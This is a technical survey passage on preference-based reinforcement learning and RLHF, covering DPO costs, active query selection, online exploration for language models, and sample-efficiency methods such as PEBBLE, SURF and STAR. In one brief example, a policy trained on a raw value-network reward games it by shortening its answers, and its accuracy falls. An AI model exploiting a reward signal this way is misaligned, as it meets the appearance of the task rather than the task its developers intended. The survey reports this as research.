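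$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l is the other one. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the other. The ratio of the first probability to the second has grown by a factor of 4, so the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000.

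Only the policy and the reference model remain, which halves memory use in the example to 72 GB. The reference model's probabilities never change, so calculating them in advance saves another 8 GB. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) reduces memory use further by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

The saving in time is larger, because the policy no longer generates answers during training. One pass over the 200,000 pairs would take about 23 GPU-hours, compared with about 460 for training a reward model and then running 300 updates of PPO. In measurements for CantoneseLLM v2, reinforcement learning with a programmatic reward took 1,697 GPU-hours, while preference optimization and two other training stages together took 327.

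### What goes missing with the reward model

If the comparisons covered every possible answer and the network could represent any policy, DPO and training with a reward model would give the same result. But real datasets cover only a few answers per prompt, and the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Dividing the chosen answer's probability by two and the other's by eight gives the same loss as in the example above. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody has compared, and DPO has no reward model to score them.

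Collecting comparisons of the policy's new answers can correct this, but a person or a model has to label them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with SE-POPO, a reward model labeled them, so one was still needed even though the method had removed it from the policy's training.

Li and colleagues reused a frozen value network as the only reward for training three policies, without further labels. The network had learned to predict whether a mathematical answer would be correct by training on about 560,000 automatically checked attempts. The three policies averaged 47.2 to 47.4% on the two mathematics tests, compared with 48.3% for a policy that received checked rewards throughout. This worked only after the researchers corrected the network's scores for answer length and converted them to pass or fail. In an earlier run with the raw scores, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within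 100 updates, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

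## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Labeling a comparison takes the same effort whether or not the reward model learns from it, so choosing more informative comparisons can reduce the number of labels needed. Researchers call this active query selection. The system collects a large pool of candidate pairs, estimates the reward model's uncertainty about each one, and shows people only the most uncertain pairs. It then retrains on the answers and scores the pool again, because one answer can make many other comparisons uninformative.

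A single reward model gives each clip a score but doesn't indicate how reliable that score is. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. Their scores are mostly similar for behaviour like that in the labelled clips and differ more for other behaviour.

### One choice among three questions

Suppose three reward models predict which of two robot clips a person will prefer. The table gives each model's probability that the person picks the first clip.

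| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or falling | 93% | 95% | 97% | 95% | 0.0003 | 0.004 bits |
| Two similar walks | 48% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 0.0003 | 0.001 bits |
| Walking or hopping | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0.107 | 0.354 bits |

The simplest rule is to ask about the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. This rule can't distinguish the comparison of the two similar walks from the comparison of walking with hopping. All three models predict about 50% for the similar walks, so neither answer would change their predictions. For walking and hopping, the models' predictions conflict, and only their average is close to 50%.

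Scoring pairs by disagreement, measured here by the variance of the predictions, picks out walking or hopping at once. Expected information does too, by a slightly longer route:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

H is the entropy of an answer, which runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for a coin toss. M is the number of models, p_m is the prediction of model m, and p̄ is the average prediction. For walking or hopping, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, while the three models' predictions have entropies of 0.47, 1 and 0.47, which average 0.65. The difference of 0.35 bits is the uncertainty that an answer can remove, and the remaining 0.65 bits come from the person's own unpredictability.

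If the three models start out equally plausible and the person picks walking, the models' probabilities become 60%, 33% and 7%. If the person compared the similar walks instead, each probability would stay within two percentage points of one third.

Variance and expected information don't always rank comparisons the same way. Comparing walking with falling has the same variance as comparing the two similar walks, but five times the expected information. The person will almost certainly pick walking, but a vote for falling would raise the probability of model 1 to 47%.

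### Choosing a whole batch

Scoring each pair separately works badly when people answer many questions at once. If the highest-scoring pair in a large pool compares a clip of walking with a clip of hopping, the next highest probably compares two other clips of the same movements, and its answer would mostly repeat the first.

Experimental design, a branch of statistics, scores the batch as a whole. The calculation is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each comparison then reduces to a list of numbers x, the differences between the two trajectories' feature totals, and it gives information only about features that differ. A common criterion called D-optimal design picks the batch with the largest determinant of

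$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{x} x x^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. A larger determinant means that a smaller region of weights remains plausible.

Suppose the two features are speed and height, and λ = 1. Two candidate pairs differ by 2 in speed only, and a third differs by 1.5 in height only. Asking about either speed pair alone raises the determinant from 1 to 5, and asking about the height pair alone raises it to 3.25. A rule that scores pairs separately would therefore choose both speed pairs, which together raise the determinant to 9 and shrink the plausible region to a third of its original area. One speed pair and the height pair together raise the determinant to 16.25 and shrink the region to about a quarter.

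*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats query selection as this kind of design problem, but multiplies each term in the sum by its Fisher information, p(1 − p). The same approach can help choose which annotator to ask. The calculation is only approximate for deep networks, and researchers have not fully studied how accurate it is.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) build D-optimal design into an algorithm for reinforcement learning, which works as follows:

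1. The agent collects pairs of trajectories for a while without asking anyone about them.
2. Collection pauses once the determinant for all the pairs has grown by a set factor, 1 + C.
3. The algorithm picks the pair that raises the determinant most, then the next, and so on. It may pick the same pair more than once. It stops early if the chosen questions reach the determinant that one question about every pair would have given.
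4. People answer the chosen questions, and the algorithm updates its reward weights.

A hundred pairs that each differ by 0.1 in speed add a total of 1 to the speed entry of V, while a single pair that differs by 2 adds 4. A handful of questions can therefore be enough to cover a pool full of nearly identical trajectories.

Several people can also answer a batch in parallel, without waiting for the next question. The number of batches grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. With C = 1, doubling a long run adds at most about one batch per feature, and the guarantee on regret gets worse by a factor of about 1.4.

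Choosing comparisons carefully can't improve on the worst-case tradeoff between regret and the number of answers, which also limits Wu and Sun's algorithm, but easier tasks may need far fewer answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues ran a test that used simulated labels to teach a cart to balance a pole. The version with D-optimal design performed best and needed significantly fewer answers than the versions without it. All the versions performed nearly as well as training on the true reward.

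It is even possible to choose every comparison before collecting any human feedback. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) first learn how the environment works without using a reward. They then look for pairs of policies whose features differ in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered, run those policies, and send all the resulting trajectories to people in one batch.

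Because the agent learns the environment without human help, the number of answers it needs depends on the reward's features, not on the number of situations. For 1,000 situations, 4 actions, 5 reward features and reward gaps up to 2, the leading terms give about 2,300 answers divided by the square of the acceptable error, compared with about 20 million for an earlier algorithm that asks about every pair it collects. The agent still has to collect as many trajectories, so the method reduces only the human work. The same trajectories can be reused later to learn other rewards.

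When the questions are fixed in advance, later ones can't depend on earlier answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) criticizes standard designs on related grounds, because they mostly guard against the worst case and don't adapt to the difficulty of the particular problem. It proposes a design whose guarantee adapts to that difficulty, and a simpler rule that greedily picks uncertain pairs.

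### Informative questions about irrelevant behaviour

Active selection has worked surprisingly poorly in practice, given all this theory. Christiano and colleagues' disagreement rule sometimes did worse than random choice, and Ibarz and colleagues dropped it. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains why a comparison can improve the reward model without helping the agent.

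Many robot-learning methods store the agent's past experience and choose clips to compare from all of it. The reward model's predictions are often least certain for clips from early training, since these show odd behaviour that few labels cover. But if the robot no longer falls over sideways, it hardly matters how the reward model ranks two clips of it falling that way.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that had to cross a 10-by-10 square to a goal as quickly as possible. They trained it with PEBBLE under three rules for choosing questions: random clips from the whole store, the clips on which the ensemble disagreed most, and clips from recent behaviour. The random and high-disagreement clips typically lay outside the area the current policy visited. The agent learned much faster from questions about recent behaviour.

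QPA picks comparisons at random from the latest trajectories, usually the last ten, and needs only one reward model. The policy also draws half its training data from these trajectories, so it trains where the reward model is most accurate. With the same number of answers from a simulated teacher, QPA clearly beat PEBBLE on all six walking, running and standing tasks. Drawing a fifth or half of the comparisons from all stored trajectories, in the hope of finding better behaviour, made the results worse.

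Only part of QPA's gain came from its choice of questions. It also cuts each labelled pair into shorter ones to get more training data, and Hu and colleagues found that recent questions worked best when combined with recent training data.

Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, such as the one in the original Atari experiments, avoid the problem but need many more environment interactions.

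Later tests of QPA were less favourable. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on six robot-arm tasks with a simulated teacher, where its average success rate after a million steps was 53%, the same as PEBBLE's. QPA did better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). The window result may be because, until the arm touches the window, its recent clips give the teacher no reason to prefer one over another.

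### Questions a person can answer

Ni and colleagues' method looks for pairs that people can easily tell apart. The reward model may be highly uncertain about clips in which a robot arm barely moves, but a person comparing them has little to judge and may give the wrong answer.

The method samples random pairs of clips and keeps the 30% with the most movement, measured by how spread out the gripper's positions are. From these it selects the pairs whose main directions of movement differ most. A separate mechanism gives the agent a bonus for visiting places that are common in the clips people have judged but rare in its own recent experience.

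The two parts raised PEBBLE's average success rate from 53% to 86%. They raised the average from 54% to 97% when added to MRN, a method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent learns from it. On the door-locking task, the MRN version reached nearly 100% success with 250 answers, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Ni and colleagues describe this as at least a fourfold gain in feedback efficiency, but the gain includes the effect of the exploration bonus. Each part helped when they tested it alone.

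A perfect simulated teacher gave the labels, so the gain can't come from the questions being easier to answer. Perhaps clips with more movement give more information about the task. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, success rates dropped sharply. If clearer pairs reduce human error, the method could do even better with people, but an experiment with a simulated teacher can't show whether they reduce it.

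An answer that everyone can predict carries almost no information, but a question can be easy for the person and still informative for the learner, because the two can be uncertain about different things. Suppose the three models in the earlier example gave walking a 99%, 99% and 1% chance of being preferred to hopping. Each model would predict an easy choice for the person, but the models would differ on which option the person would pick. The expected information would then be 0.84 bits, more than twice as much as before.

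### Asking about what a demonstration missed

Demonstrations may indicate what a robot still needs to learn. Someone guiding an arm that carries coffee might keep the cup upright and away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person. Updating on those demonstrations in the ordinary way, as in Bıyık and colleagues' DemPref, can leave the robot confidently wrong about the neglected feature. It then uses its first few questions to correct the mistake.

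*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) sorts the features into three groups before the questions begin. The robot keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations handled consistently. For neglected features, it discards its estimate and treats every weight as equally plausible. It assumes a weight near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant, such as distance to an apple. The ordinary expected-information criterion then picks pairs that differ in the neglected features, because their weights are the most uncertain.

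In simulation, the method beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across all 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions on a task in which the robot carries a utensil past a stove and a person, with two features neglected.

The robot can also explain a question by naming the feature it is uncertain about. In a study with 12 participants, who answered ten questions per task, the corrected starting point and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and the two together improved it more. The explanation also made questions easier to answer and lowered the workload, but participants had no significant preference for it. One said they weren't sure how much weight to give the feature compared with the others.

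That participant had noticed a real weakness, because if people look only at distance to the person, their answers can't show how much of that distance to give up to keep the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions and then lowered performance. The human study also gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so it doesn't measure the harm from misidentifying them.

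Merker and colleagues compared the workload of participants in their study with that of a different group, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Answering questions was far less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 points), but the difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) was not significant.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

A language model can produce new candidate answers for any prompt, so there are plenty of pairs to choose from. The largest reported reduction in labels from choosing among them comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary offline training with 200,000.

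They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, which had already trained on demonstrations, and used 200,000 prompts on subjects from coding to creative writing. Their four algorithms differ in when the models learn and which answers the rater compares:

| Algorithm | When the models learn | Answers the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all labels are in | Two from the starting model |
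| Periodic | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Two from the latest retrained model |
| Online | After every 64 labels | Two of the current model's 16 answers, at random |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The two of the 16 on which the ensemble disagrees most |

Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the information-directed algorithm uses 100 ensemble members to estimate the probability that the rater will pick the first answer. It then selects the pair whose estimates have the greatest variance.

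A hundred separate reward models of this size would require far too much computation, so the ensemble members share one large network that processes the prompt and answer. Each member adds two small networks on top. One is trained on the labels, and the other keeps its random starting values, which helps keep the members' predictions different for answers unlike any the rater has judged. Together, all the small networks make up less than 5% of the model's parameters.

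In one example, the task is to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a choice between them would provide little information. The pair with the most variance is "positive" and "Neutral."

After each batch of 64 labels, the algorithm adjusts the reward model and then the policy, without starting either again from scratch. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while under this kind of training and then collapsed. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave up some performance. Asghari and colleagues found a simpler cure, which they call an affirmative nudge. If p is the predicted chance that the rater prefers an answer to its rival, the training signal for that answer is

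$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number. Suppose p is 70% for the better answer and 30% for the other. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2, which cancel out. With ε = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training favours the model's own answers slightly on balance. The collapse no longer occurred. The paper gives no theoretical explanation for this, and it deliberately omits details that someone would need to reproduce the results.

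The algorithm uses fewer labels than the offline method and also generates fewer answers in total. For each label, it generates 16 answers to the prompt being labelled and 16 to another prompt used only to train the policy, which comes to 640,000 answers for 20,000 labels. The offline method generates four answers per label, two for the rater and two during policy training, which comes to 800,000 answers for 200,000 labels.

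### Online learning and query choice

The tenfold saving is the combined effect of learning continually and choosing pairs by variance. The online algorithm picks its pairs at random, so its lead over the offline one measures the benefit of learning continually, including the nudge and the extra policy training. Asghari and colleagues' plots show a substantial gain from this step and a further substantial gain from choosing pairs by variance.

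Continual learning helps because the rater judges answers that the current model writes, as in Ziegler and colleagues' online summarisation experiment. The explicit reward model also mattered. When Asghari and colleagues instead updated the policy directly from choices, as direct preference optimization does, the best version beat offline training but fell well short of their online algorithm.

In these experiments, a program did all the labelling in place of human raters. It was built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro model, which had trained on real human feedback. The program scored each answer and chose between answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner's reward model assumes that raters choose in exactly this way, and the same program graded the final models. The test therefore shows that the algorithm learns one complicated set of preferences quickly,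 but not how well it learns from raters who tire or disagree with each other.

Training would also have to wait for human raters, because each round of questions depends on the previous answers. Training on 20,000 labels takes about 313 rounds of 64, so if a team needed ten minutes for each round, the waits would add up to 52 hours. That would be worth it for expert labels, since 180,000 fewer labels would save $2.9 million at the lawyers' rate of $16 per judgment.

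Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion gathered offline, a 1,000-fold gain. Nobody has run either experiment. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each algorithm,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants, and extended both curves far beyond the data. The projection is very sensitive to b, which sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If the gain is exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels, reaching 1,000-fold at a million requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline training. With a ratio of 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

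### When random pairs do as well

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration for language models reported two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts. Other results from 2026 are mixed.

Zhang and colleagues used a bonus that favours pairs unlike those already compared. They found modest gains over other online methods with the same number of training rounds. On general prompts, their model beat the starting model 92.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for online direct preference optimization. The gain was larger on medium-difficulty programming problems, where the success rate rose from 14.5% to 18.8%. The labels for the programming problems came from running the programs on test cases.

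In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection over random selection. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters by online direct preference optimization, using other models as judges. Each cycle of questions and training took about 20 times as long with active selection, and the win rates hardly changed.

Active selection sometimes prevented large drops in accuracy. When Gemma-2B was trained on random pairs to be harmless, its average accuracy on seven general tests fell by 9.6 percentage points under one judge, because some runs collapsed completely. With active selection, accuracy stayed the same. This benefit was much smaller for the stronger models.

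Their selection rule is quite different from the ensemble method. It picks prompts to which the model gives varied answers, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. A model's answers can vary in wording even when it has little uncertainty about which is best, and a large predicted difference often means that the model already predicts the rater's choice with confidence. In the earlier example, this rule would choose the comparison between walking and falling. The result is therefore weak evidence against choosing pairs by disagreement.

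In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared many selection rules directly. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 open models, used a rule to choose two, and had a large language model judge them. They used the labels to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimization and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement in average test score over starting scores of 0.506 for the fine-tuned model and 0.290 for the reward model.

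| Pair chosen for each prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely best and one likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large Qwen model's answer over a small one's, unjudged | +0.137 | +0.100 |

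For fine-tuning, the most uncertain pairs worked worse than random ones, but pairs with a large expected difference worked far better. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large expected difference outperformed models trained on 60,000 random or uncertain pairs. The reward model did slightly better with uncertain pairs than with random ones, but the difference is within the noise.

Choosing two answers that are both likely to be good worked badly for both purposes. This seems to contradict the theory behind methods such as SE-POPO, in which the way to keep learning is to compare good answers with each other, but the settings differ. SE-POPO compares the current model's own answers and improves the model over several rounds, while Melikidze and colleagues trained their model once on a fixed set of answers from other models. Direct preference optimization can also teach the model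 to avoid a good answer when both answers are good.

The labels that best improve a reward model may therefore not be the best examples for training a policy. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm has the rater compare the two answers on which the ensemble disagrees most, and it trains the policy on both that pair and the two answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest.

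## Getting more from each answer and each interaction

Besides choosing better questions, researchers have tried to learn more from the answers and experience they already have.

### Storing and rescoring experience

Many later methods for robots build on PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, designed to reuse everything the agent has done. It works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without any human feedback and stores this experience.
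2. A person compares pairs of clips, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far.
3. The algorithm uses the new reward model to rescore every stored step.
4. The policy trains on both old and new experience. After a set number of steps (20,000 on the walking tasks), the algorithm returns to step 2.

The first step addresses a problem with early questions. An untrained robot twitches at random, so its clips look alike and are hard to judge. During exploration, PEBBLE instead rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations:

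$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \ln \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here, s is the current situation and s⁽ᵏ⁾ is its k-th closest neighbour among the stored situations. The robot earns a reward of −2.3 for a posture at a distance of 0.1 from this neighbour and 0.7 for one at a distance of 2. It therefore tries varied movements, which give people something to compare.

The third step makes it safe to reuse old experience. Suppose the first reward model gave standing still a reward of 0.8, and later labels lowered this to 0.1. If the stored steps kept their old scores, the policy would keep learning that standing still is good. Christiano and colleagues' algorithms avoided this problem by learning only from fresh experience. PEBBLE instead uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can learn from experience collected by earlier policies.

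With 1,400 labels from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also updated Christiano and colleagues' method to use PPO, but it did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels.

PEBBLE also performed as well as training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks, but these took far more labels. The label budgets ranged from 2,500 to 10,000 on four tasks, and were 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping a block into a hole. At 750 labels an hour, a person would take about 67 hours to provide 50,000.

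Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on a four-legged robot. Rescoring improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the older method on two of the three walking and running tasks.

Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, say PEBBLE's main limitation is the computation that rescoring requires. For these simulated robots, rescoring seems to add little. On the two-legged walker, 1,400 labels arrive in ten sessions, so the algorithm rescores about a million stored steps in total. If the policy updates once per step, training it processes about 200 million stored steps over the same period. Rescoring would take more computation with video input, a larger reward model or more frequent sessions.

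### Labels from the reward model itself

PEBBLE reuses experience to train the policy, but its reward model learns only from pairs that someone has labelled. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two ways to give the reward model more training data.

The first is pseudo-labelling. The reward model predicts the winner of an unlabelled pair, and the algorithm treats this prediction as a label if its predicted probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these correspond to reward gaps of 4.6 and 6.9.

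The second is cropping. If a person prefers one 50-step clip to another, they would probably also prefer a slightly shorter piece of it. Because the reward model adds up scores over steps, the algorithm cuts both clips to the same length, but it chooses each starting point separately. Cutting 50 steps to 45 leaves six possible starting points in each clip, so one answer gives 36 different pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, so they are much less useful than 36 separate answers. The label may also be wrong for a cropped pair, for instance if the robot fell over in the last five steps and the crop removes the fall.

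Pseudo-labels contain no new information about what the person wants, and a prediction that is 99% certain has little effect on training. The gradient that widens the gap between two clips' scores is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.01 for this pair, compared with 0.5 for a human answer to which the model gave a 50% probability. Pseudo-labels probably help more when combined with cropping, where the model predicts the winner from the full clips and then trains on the cropped ones. If its confidence in the cropped pair is only 90%, the gradient is ten times as large, and the model learns to score similar behaviour consistently.

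With a simulated teacher, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks when both used the same number of labels, and on four it matched an agent trained on the true reward. SURF needed 400 labels to open a window as reliably as that agent, while Lee and colleagues had used 2,500 for PEBBLE. On the two-legged walker with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both worked best.

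The reward model can train on its own mistakes. Suppose the first few labels teach it to reward only upright posture. It may then assign a 99.9% probability that a person would prefer a robot standing still to one that stumbles forward, and training on that pseudo-label reinforces the error until a person contradicts it. When Park and colleagues lowered the threshold to 95%, performance fell. It also fell slightly when they used seven unlabelled pairs for every labelled one instead of four, which they attribute to overfitting to the unlabelled data.

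Human errors could make this worse. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that mistakes are much harder to filter out when they depend on what the clips show than when they are random. For example, a non-expert might fail to recognise that two movements are similar. A reward model could learn the pattern in such mistakes with high confidence and repeat it in its pseudo-labels. Park and colleagues' experiments don't test this because their simulated teacher made no mistakes.

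### Pre-training on other tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained the reward model on ten earlier tasks before asking people for preferences on a new one, because what the model learns on one task can help with another. A reward model for opening a door, for example, needs to represent the handle, the gripper and the distance between them, and much of this is also useful for opening a drawer.

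They did not simply fit one model to all ten tasks, because behaviour that is right for opening a drawer is wrong for closing it. Instead, they used an existing technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights ψ that adapt quickly:

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

D_i is the set of labels for task i, L is the usual cross-entropy loss and α is the size of a training step. The expression in the first position is the weights after one training step on task i. The procedure therefore evaluates the starting weights by how well the model predicts preferences after this step.

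Each time it receives labels for a new task, the algorithm returns to the starting weights and adapts them to all the labels so far. Restarting matters because the labels change as the policy improves. A version that kept training the same weights usually did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full algorithm.

With 200 to 2,500 simulated labels per task, the method matched the true reward on every robot-arm task except button pressing, five of the six. These budgets were one twentieth of PEBBLE's largest, and PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels. On three tasks, halving the method's label budgets made almost no difference.

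Hejna and Sadigh used 25 variations of each of the ten earlier tasks and 6,000 labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. At 750 labels an hour, people would need 2,000 hours to provide them. The team instead used a program to generate the labels from known rewards, and collected the behaviour mainly with policies that already solved those ten tasks.

The six new tasks needed 4,900 labels in total, compared with 98,000 at 20 times the budget, a saving of about 15,500 per task. If people had provided the 1.5 million labels for the earlier tasks, the method would have to be used on about 97 new tasks before it saved any human labels overall. This assumes that pre-training needs all 1.5 million, which the experiments didn't test. The method makes most sense for someone who already has many solved tasks with known rewards.

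The new task also has to resemble the earlier ones. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a very different task. Another approach is to pre-train without rewards or labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) does this for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, to reduce the number of labels they need.

### Practising in a learned model of the world

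Pre-training the reward model saves labels, but the robot still has to move to generate clips and improve its policy. A dynamics model can reduce this movement by predicting how a situation will change after each action, so the agent can try out behaviour without acting. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) combines such a network with preference queries in a method called MoP-RL.

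The robot first collects experience by moving at random or seeking unfamiliar situations, and this experience is used to train the dynamics model. To choose an action, the planner generates many random action sequences, predicts where each would lead and adds up the reward model's scores for each one. It keeps the best sequences, generates new ones similar to them and repeats this several times. The robot then performs only the first action of the resulting plan and plans again.

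The planner's early attempts are mostly poor and its later ones better, so they give people a varied set of trajectories to compare. The robot has not carried out these predicted trajectories, so asking about them takes no extra interaction and doesn't risk the robot hitting something.

In a simple maze with 60 labels, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 exploratory runs to learn how the maze worked, while PEBBLE had used 150, so the totals were 1,030 and 350 runs.

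MoP-RL saves runs only if several people use the same robot, because they can share its dynamics model, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. If PEBBLE's exploration can also be shared, teaching n users takes 1,000 + 30n runs with MoP-RL and 150 + 200n with PEBBLE. These totals are equal at five users. On a task in which a robot arm scratches a person's itch, the same calculation makes them equal at about 26 users, although MoP-RL also scored higher there.

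Errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one. If the model predicts that an arm moves 1 centimetre per step when it really moves 0.9, the predicted position is 5 centimetres off after 50 steps. Errors accumulate faster when small differences grow, as they do for a robot losing its balance. An error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps. Planning again after every action limits these errors, because each new plan starts from the robot's actual position.

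The planner can also amplify these errors because it picks the sequences with the highest predicted reward, which favours those whose results the dynamics model overestimates. A person may then correctly prefer a predicted movement that the robot can't perform. The label is still useful for learning what the person wants, but it doesn't correct the prediction.

Learning from images was harder. When the agent saw the maze only as images, MoP-RL reached the goal in 25% of attempts after 1,000 labels, while PEBBLE never did. Ten demonstrations raised MoP-RL's success rate to 69%. The algorithm imitated the demonstrations inside the dynamics model with different amounts of random noise, and automatically labelled the less noisy attempts as better.

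Nabail and colleagues' method learns the dynamics and the reward together during training, without earlier experience, demonstrations or a pre-trained model.

### Overfitting to a few labels

A neural network can fit 100 labels perfectly and still judge new behaviour badly, and the usual loss encourages this overfitting. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, the loss is 0.31 when A's predicted reward is 1 higher than B's, 0.05 when it is 3 higher and 0.002 when it is 6 higher. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger gap always lowers it, even though the label only records which clip is better. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers, which limits the effect of a wrong label, but a larger gap still lowers the loss for a right one.

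The method of Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, gives the gap a target. If the person picks A, the reward model trains towards a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. The loss is then lowest when the gap is

$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.05, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9, where it is 0.20. It is 0.36 at a gap of 1 and 0.30 at a gap of 6, so training now penalises overconfidence. A larger ε worked better on tasks with few labels and a smaller one on tasks with many, as one would expect if more data reduces overfitting.

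Even with a good reward model, the agent can learn a poor policy if it overestimates the long-term value of its actions. Suppose three actions are each worth 10, but the agent estimates them at 9, 10 and 12. It picks the third and expects 12. The algorithm uses this expectation to value earlier actions, so the error spreads to those estimates too.

STAR therefore trains a second value network only on actions the agent has taken. It then penalises the policy for deviating from the one derived from this more conservative network. On the Cheetah Run task, STAR overestimated values by 7%, compared with 25% for MRN and 32% for SURF.

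Bai and colleagues tested STAR on 18 main tasks. In six of them, a simulated teacher provided between 100 and 4,000 labels during training. Dividing each score by that of SAC trained on the true reward gave averages of 0.94 for STAR, 0.70 for MRN, 0.53 for PEBBLE and 0.43 for SURF. The paper reports STAR's lead over MRN as a 34.8% improvement.

The other 12 tasks used fixed datasets and 100 to 1,000 labels from people with experience of robotic tasks. The paper reports a gain of 29.7% on the eight walking and maze tasks, but in its table STAR averages about 75 and the best rival, DTR, about 72, which is a gain of 4%. On the four robot-arm tasks, another method, IPL, beat STAR by 79.3 to 77.0.

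### The methods compared

| Method | What it saves | What it needs instead | Labels per task | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Labels and interactions | Stored experience, rescoring and 10,000 exploratory steps | 400–1,400 for walking and running, 2,500–50,000 for robot arms | Simulated; the researchers taught a few extra behaviours |
| SURF | Labels | A reward model whose confident predictions are right | 100 or 1,000 for walking and running, 400 for opening a window | Simulated |
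| Few-shot pre-training | Labels | Ten solved tasks and 1.5 million generated labels | 200–2,500 | Simulated; four people in smaller tests |
| MoP-RL | Interactions during preference learning | 1,000–5,000 exploratory runs | 60–1,000 | Simulated |
| STAR | Labels | A second value network and a suitable ε | 100–4,000 online, 100–1,000 offline | Simulated online; people offline |

### Tests with people

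The sixfold and twentyfold savings were both measured with simulated teachers. Hejna and Sadigh provide the most direct comparison using human teachers. Four users, all familiar with robot learning, each gave 48 answers to an agent using the new method and 48 to one using PEBBLE. The task was to move a simulated two-jointed arm to a target. The new method did better for all four users, but its performance began to decline when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

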